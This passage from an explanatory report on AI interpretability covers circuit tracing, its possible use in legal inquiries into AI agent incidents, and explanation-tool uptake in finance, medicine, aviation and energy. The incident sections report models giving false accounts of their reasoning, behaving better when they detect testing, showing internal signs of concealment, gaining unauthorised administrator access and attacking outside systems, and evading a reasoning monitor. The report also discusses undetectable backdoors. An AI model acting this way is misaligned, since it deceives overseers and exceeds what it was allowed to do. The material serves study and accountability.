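ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and x̂ is an approximate reconstruction of x. Training determines the values of W, V, b and c. The first part of the loss penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises having many active entries. Each entry in f is a feature. Researchers look at the texts that activate it most and give it a label, such as "Texas".

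**Tracing circuits.** Researchers then estimate how much each active feature contributes to later ones, typically by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. The resulting diagram of the route from the prompt to the output is called a circuit.

**Testing by intervention.** The diagram is only a hypothesis. Researchers test it by suppressing a feature or replacing it with another and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

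Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic applied a closely related method to Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). The model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram led from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model wrote "Sacramento". If it had memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, the replacement should not have had this effect.

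The same study found a case in which the model gave a false account of how it reached an answer. A user asked for a calculation too hard for the model and suggested an answer. The model wrote out steps that arrived at that answer, but the diagram showed that it had worked backwards from the user's suggestion. AISI lacks this sort of evidence for Mythos 5, though the example involved only one short calculation. Even on short prompts, the method gave the researchers a satisfying insight only about a quarter of the time.

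### Findings on individual neurons

Researchers trained separate sets of features because they thought that a network's units, called neurons, mixed unrelated concepts. Two publications challenge this view. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one openly available language model have a single main job, if positive and negative activity are counted separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) found that a neuron seldom contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

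This would help investigators if it also holds for the models in these incidents. Opposing experts could examine the same neurons in the saved model, instead of each training a separate set of features and arguing over whose was better. They would still have to explain how very many neurons combined over a run of several days.

### What it could add to an inquiry

The most promising use of interpretability here is to check whether a model's good behaviour depends on recognising that it is being tested. Investigators could look for the internal features linked to that recognition, suppress them and rerun the scenario. Anthropic tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, and misbehaviour became more common. A similar experiment on the newer models might help resolve the disagreement with AISI.

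Investigators could also check when a feature for "this person is simulated" became active. If it became active only after the model had settled on the attack, and suppressing it did not change what the model did, the written belief would look like a justification for the attack rather than its cause.

Internal evidence might also reveal concealment that doesn't appear in a model's written reasoning. The AI safety project Failure-First notes that Anthropic found internal signs of rule-breaking and concealment in an earlier model, Mythos Preview, even where its written reasoning gave no clear indication of them. These signs don't show that the model had a hidden goal, and Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes Anthropic as "fairly confident" that it was trying to complete users' tasks by unwanted means. A feature labelled "concealment" may also become active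 when a model only reads about concealment, so an expert would have to show that the feature affected the model's action.

Access is a more basic obstacle. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) points out that most methods require a model's weights and internal activity, which the leading companies usually keep private. Much of the research also uses small models and simplified tasks.

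### Showing that a dangerous mechanism is absent

After an incident, a company may retrain its model and say the problem is gone. Orgad and colleagues doubt that anyone can credibly claim a model has no deceptive capabilities without understanding how it makes decisions. Interpretability may be necessary to support such a claim, but it can't yet show that the claim is true.

Researchers can show that the model has a harmful circuit by finding one, but to show that it has none they would need a complete account of the network. The reconstruction x̂ always leaves some of x unexplained, and a harmful mechanism could be in that part. The mechanism could also consist of many features that look harmless separately, or become active only on inputs that nobody has tried.

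Even extensive testing can miss rare attacks and hidden triggers. By the 3/n rule, a model that never attacks in 300 independent runs could still attack in up to 1% of similar runs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and at a 1% rate, about 100 of every 10,000 would attack. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, if unforgeable digital signatures exist, whoever trains a classifier can build in a secret trigger that no practical amount of input-output testing will find. Nobody suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic did this, but the proof means that such testing cannot, in general, guarantee that a model has no hidden trigger.

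### What California and the EU want to know

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times reported the state's allegation that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. This is a claim about the company's precautions, and the most useful evidence so far is a series of dates in METR's report:

- **May:** OpenAI's agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training.
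- **26 June:** An agent gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system.
- **4 July:** Heavy use by agents caused an outage of that system, and a security investigation began the next day.
- **7 July:** OpenAI approved a restart of the tests, after clearing the system and working on the weakness it had found.
- **8 July:** Agents were exchanging messages again.

California would have to establish who at OpenAI knew about each event before the restart. The company may reply that it had dealt with the problem as it then understood it. Staff messages, security reports and the approval of the restart could settle this. METR's inquiry did not cover whether the safeguards were adequate. The agents' reasoning is of little help here, because an agent's statement that Hugging Face was off limits does not show what any employee knew.

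The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly in December.

Some lawyers argue that the AI Act does not apply, because it exempts research and testing before a model's release. That argument is stronger for OpenAI's main model, which the company did not intend to release, than for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act's definition of such testing seems to cover planned trials, not agents that escape a simulation.

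| Question | Evidence needed | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Could the agents reach outside systems? | Network settings and access logs | Precautions |
| What warnings did the company have? | Incident reports and staff messages | Precautions |
| Who approved the test, and with which safeguards off? | Test plans and approvals | Precautions |
| Would a clearer instruction have prevented the attack? | The saved model, the transcript and repeated replays | Model's behaviour |
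| Did the stated reason cause the action? | Weights, internal activity and interventions | Inner workings |
| Is the mechanism absent from the new version? | No reliable method exists | Inner workings |

California could win on the first three questions without resolving the others. In the UK case, AISI itself would have to answer part of those three questions, since it had deliberately allowed internet access and had the cyber safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, so closer monitoring might have caught the problem early. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames this incident and the company's own earlier ones on "a failure of operational security" and on two problems with the model, one of which was motivated reasoning.

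Questions about a company's precautions and a model's inner workings overlap when the company relies on software that checks the model's reasoning for signs of trouble. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in one of the company's own incidents, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. A company that cites such a monitor as a safeguard should have to show that it works when the model's written reasoning is wrong.

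## How use of interpretability tools differs between sectors

Most British financial firms that use AI also use some kind of explanation tool. There seems to be no comparable survey of hospitals, airlines, grid operators or factories, so any comparison between sectors must rely partly on regulators' guidance and individual deployments. Published research is a poor substitute for a survey because a paper that applies SHAP to a compressor shows that the tool runs on such data, but not that any factory uses it.

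### Banks and other financial firms

The most useful figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). It received 118 responses, 50 of them from UK banks. Among firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance, an overall ranking of a model's inputs, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods. Using several may be a sensible precaution, but because methods often disagree, it also lets a firm pick the result it prefers.

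The percentages are shares of firms, not of decisions. About 90 of the firms used AI, so 81% is only about 70 firms. The median large UK bank had 39 uses of AI, and a bank that ran SHAP on one of them would apparently count the same as one that ran it on all 39. The figures also don't show who saw the explanations or whether anyone checked that they were faithful.

Shapley values are probably popular partly because of the models these firms use. Gradient boosting, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of all uses, far more than any other model type. SHAP has a fast version for such models and doesn't change their predictions.

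Firms that had interpretability tools did not necessarily understand their AI systems. Of the firms using or planning to use AI, 46% reported only a partial understanding of it and 34% a complete one. The Bank of England attributed the partial understanding largely to the use of models bought from other companies.

That problem has since grown. The two regulators published a new survey of 196 firms on 26 October 2026. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86% of the firms used AI. Generative AI made up 56% of the reported systems. A short list of input scores suits a loan model with 20 inputs much better than a system that reads a long document and writes a page about it.

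Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that UK financial firms considered most important, compared with 35% in 2024 (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of systems they had built themselves, only 24% reported it for bought systems, and 81% relied on the supplier's assurances and the contract. The regulators warn that the two surveys had different respondents and scope, so the increase since 2024 is less certain than the 2026 gap in knowledge between built and bought systems.

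Bankers may also be willing to accept less transparency. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) describes a poll of 300 banking executives in 31 countries, which FT Longitude conducted in June and July. It found that 63% would consider trading transparency for performance, and only 18% had fully working governance for AI models. SAS and Microsoft, which both sell AI to banks, sponsored the poll, and executives who would consider such a trade may not make it.

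### Model risk rules in 2026

Customers' rights explain only part of this use, because banks use much of their AI for work that doesn't involve refusing customers anything. Bank supervisors also expect banks to control *model risk*, the risk of losses because a model is wrong or misused. From 2011, American supervisors advised banks to have people who did not build a model challenge it. SHAP is clearly useful to these reviewers, even if no customer ever sees the scores.

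On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking regulators replaced the 2011 guidance on model risk management. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes the new guidance as most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. regreport.info's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC, which insures bank deposits, as saying that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". The regulators also withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, as Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes.

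The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It therefore covers a gradient boosting model that scores loan applicants but not a language model that summarises their bank statements, although the language model is much harder to explain. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still requires lenders to tell applicants why they were refused.

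Britain has kept a single set of principles for all models. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set them out in a statement called SS1/23. regalert.today's *The Bank and PRA Response to HMT, DSIT and DBT on AI* (2026) summarises the April response in which the Bank and the PRA told the government they will build on these principles.

Firms are finding it difficult to apply the same principles to AI. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that risk managers from 21 firms met the PRA in October 2025 to discuss topics including explainability and bought-in models. In other discussions, firms suggested that existing methods of managing model risk may not be sustainable as AI spreads. In the 2026 survey, 54% of respondents said it was difficult to apply the principles to suppliers'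 models, making this the most commonly named governance problem. A Bank of England (2026) summary of industry meetings adds that some AI suppliers know little about the rules their banking customers must follow, which slows contract negotiations. Several participants wanted the Bank to bring the two sides together to agree minimum standards.

### Medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of AI-enabled medical devices that it has authorised, with more than a thousand entries. The list identifies the maker, the device and the medical specialty, but not the explanation methods. Even a complete list that included them would not show which explanation tools doctors use, because a device may produce saliency maps that nobody looks at.

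American law gives some makers of medical software a strong reason to explain their software's recommendations. Software that advises a doctor is exempt from regulation as a medical device if the doctor can independently review the basis for its advice and it meets certain other conditions. But the exemption does not cover software that analyses medical images, so the incentive is missing in radiology, which accounts for most devices on the FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices. In the EU, the AI Act's requirement that users can interpret a system's output will not apply to medical devices until August 2028.

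A radiologist can often manage without knowing how the software found a spot on a scan, because she can look at the spot and judge whether it is a tumour. A doctor has more reason to want an explanation when software predicts that a patient will develop a dangerous infection tomorrow, since there may be nothing to see yet.

Medicine has also long accepted treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without agreeing on how it works, because trials showed that it helped. A trial of an AI system can similarly measure whether patients do better when doctors use it. But a doctor can't learn from the trial whether the system is wrong about a particular patient, and the result may not hold at a hospital with different scanners.

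### Aviation

Aviation has unusually clear guidance on who needs an explanation. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, defines explainability in a 2024 concept paper as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results. The information must have the right level of detail and arrive at the right time, because a pilot may have only seconds to read it and an accident investigator may have months.

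The EASA paper separates explanations for pilots and air traffic controllers from those for developers, certifying authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators. The second group wants a very detailed account of the system's inner workings, which would be no use in a cockpit. This division resembles Ward's, except that Ward separates developers from investigators and EASA groups them together.

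The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls explainability "a key property that any safety-related AI-based system should possess". It also accepts that explaining how a model works may not always be possible, and in that case wants other measures to deal with the remaining risk. One such measure is to keep machine learning out of components whose failure would be most dangerous. Aviation engineers grade equipment and software by what a failure could cause, from A for a catastrophe to E for no effect on safety. At first, EASA will not accept machine learning in components graded A or B. It will accept models that learn without labelled examples only in components graded D, where a failure would have minor effects.

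This guidance is not yet binding law. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to the AI Act, and in June 2026 it published a draft (EASA, 2026) that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that act without a person present. The second extension also raises the question of who is accountable. According to the 2024 paper, existing responsibilities hold as long as a person makes or fully oversees the decisions, but EASA would have to reconsider them if authority were handed to the system.

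A paper that EASA (2026) presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September describes current uses of AI in aviation as mostly assistance to people such as crews, controllers and maintenance planners. It doesn't give the number of systems in service or say which explanation tools they include. The reinforcement learning work is still research. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* describes a controller trained by Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs Britain's en route air traffic control. The team trained it on a simulated copy of London's airspace built with data from over 20 million flights. *Guidelines on Decision Intelligence for ATM*, from another project called SafeOPS, includes SHAP charts for one airport, but these are also evidence of research rather than daily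 use.

### Energy and industrial optimisation

The evidence for energy and process control comes from individual cases. Researchers have tested explanation tools mostly in simulations, while companies that deployed learned controllers relied mainly on trials and fallback controls. The clearest deployed use of an interpretability technique is the sensitivity testing in the Trane buildings. These cases can't be used to estimate what percentage of the sector uses such tools, and they would not include a factory that runs SHAP on its boiler controller without reporting it.

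| Sector | Who demands an explanation | Who receives it | Tools | What serves instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit and banking | Credit and data protection law, bank supervisors | Refused applicants, the bank's own model checkers | Feature importance, SHAP, lists of reasons | Comparing predictions with repayments, suppliers' assurances |
| Medicine | Device regulators, doctors | Mostly doctors | Saliency maps, feature attribution; extent of use unknown | Trials, the doctor's own examination |
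| Aviation | EASA, so far through guidance | Pilots, controllers, engineers, certifiers, investigators | SHAP and others in research; extent of use unknown | Limits on critical uses, testing, backup systems |
| Energy and industry | Mostly the company's own engineers | Engineers and operators | Sensitivity tests; SHAP and decision trees in research | Simulation, trials, alarms, fixed limits |

### Why uptake differs

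The law most readily explains why lenders use interpretability tools, since lenders in America and Europe have legal duties to the applicants they refuse. But engineers ran the sensitivity tests in the Trane buildings to debug their networks, not to meet a legal demand. The AI Act's exclusion of many energy-saving systems may remove a legal reason to use interpretability tools in industry, but debugging remains a practical reason to use them.

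A related reason for the difference is whether the people affected can use an explanation. CK knew that she had been refused and could go to court, and a refused applicant can use an explanation to correct her data or contest the decision. An airline passenger can do neither during the flight, so the explanation goes to the crew beforehand and to investigators afterwards, and EASA's guidance does not count passengers among those who need explanations. Harm to identifiable people accounts for less of the difference. It distinguishes credit decisions from a cooling plant that wastes a little electricity, where nobody in particular loses, but not from aviation, where the people killed in a crash are also identifiable.

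Physical models work best for the electricity grid, where an operator can simulate a proposed switching action instead of asking for an explanation. EASA's September paper applies the same principle, in that a tool may need no formal approval of its own if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Yet EASA still asks for explanations, even though aviation also has excellent physical models. Flight simulation can show what happens if the aircraft turns left, but not whether a camera has correctly identified the runway. In medicine, doctors can't simulate a patient, but they still often rely on trials instead of explanations.

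Expertise seems to determine what kind of explanation people want more than whether they want one. The people who use SHAP in banks are largely specialists, and aviation's engineers and investigators want more detail than its pilots. Experts may still need fewer explanations when they can judge a system's output themselves, as staff in Yokkaichi did when they used their knowledge of distillation to judge the controller's valve movements. An applicant for a phone contract can't judge a credit score this way.

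The last possible explanation is loss of performance, which matters most where a readable model has to replace the original. The decision trees that copied the office battery controller and the simulated factory controller lost most or all of the gain, and an owner whose only aim is to save money is unlikely to accept that. This explanation fits banks less well. The executives in the FT Longitude poll evidently thought that transparency could reduce performance, yet explanation tools are common in British finance. SHAP avoids the conflict because the bank keeps its complex model and adds the explanation afterwards, though that explanation may not reflect the model faithfully.

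None of the five causes acts alone. Legal demand and the lack of another way to check a decision seem to account for most of the difference between credit and industry. But the causes occur together, and four sectors, only one of them with survey figures, are too few to separate them. Credit, for example, has legal duties, identifiable applicants, non-expert recipients and no physical model.

### When low uptake is reasonable

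A company gains from explanations only to the extent that they reveal mistakes its other checks would miss. A rough estimate of the yearly benefit is

benefit = N · p · (1 − m) · d · L

N is the number of decisions, p is the share that are wrong, m is the share of those mistakes that other checks catch, d is the share of the remaining mistakes that an explanation would reveal in time, and L is the loss from each mistake. The figures below are invented.

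| | Loan decisions | Cooling settings | Emergency grid switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions a year (N) | 100,000 | 100,000 | 10 |
| Wrong (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Caught by other checks (m) | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| Revealed by an explanation (d) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Loss from each mistake (L) | €500 | €5 | €10 million |
| Yearly benefit | €100,000 | €200 | €200,000 |

Given these figures, the owner of the cooling plant is right not to pay for interpretability tools. Temperature sensors and electricity meters already catch most mistakes, and each one they miss costs little. The money would probably be better spent on improving the safety layer or running trials for another month.

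The loan figures also show why lenders alone shouldn't decide whether an explanation is worth buying. If a wrong refusal costs the applicant €500 and the lender almost nothing, the lender has little reason to pay for an explanation that would save applicants €100,000. The plant owner, by contrast, pays for both the tool and the wasted electricity. Low uptake among lenders would therefore be a failure even if every lender had judged its own interests correctly.

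An emergency grid controller makes few decisions, but a single mistake could black out a city. Low uptake of interpretability tools would be hard to defend here, because nobody has time to simulate a switching action before taking it, so engineers have to check the whole policy before installing it. EASA's alternative is to keep learned systems out of the most critical jobs until someone has a convincing way to check them. This is also reasonable if the conventional system works well enough.

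The 20% is the weakest number in the table. It could be close to zero for a SHAP chart that nobody has tested against the model, and a misleading chart could persuade a reviewer to let a mistake through. High uptake therefore doesn't prove good practice. A bank counted in the 81% may understand its own loan model well but still rely on what a supplier tells it about more important systems. For those systems, the bank would gain more from a contract that lets its staff run the supplier's model on altered inputs and requires the supplier to keep old versions than from another explanation method.

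*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, consider overall accountability more important than having a person in the loop. EASA likewise warns that having a person in the loop is not enough. A loan officer who approves whatever the model recommends catches no mistakes, with or without a SHAP chart beside the recommendation.
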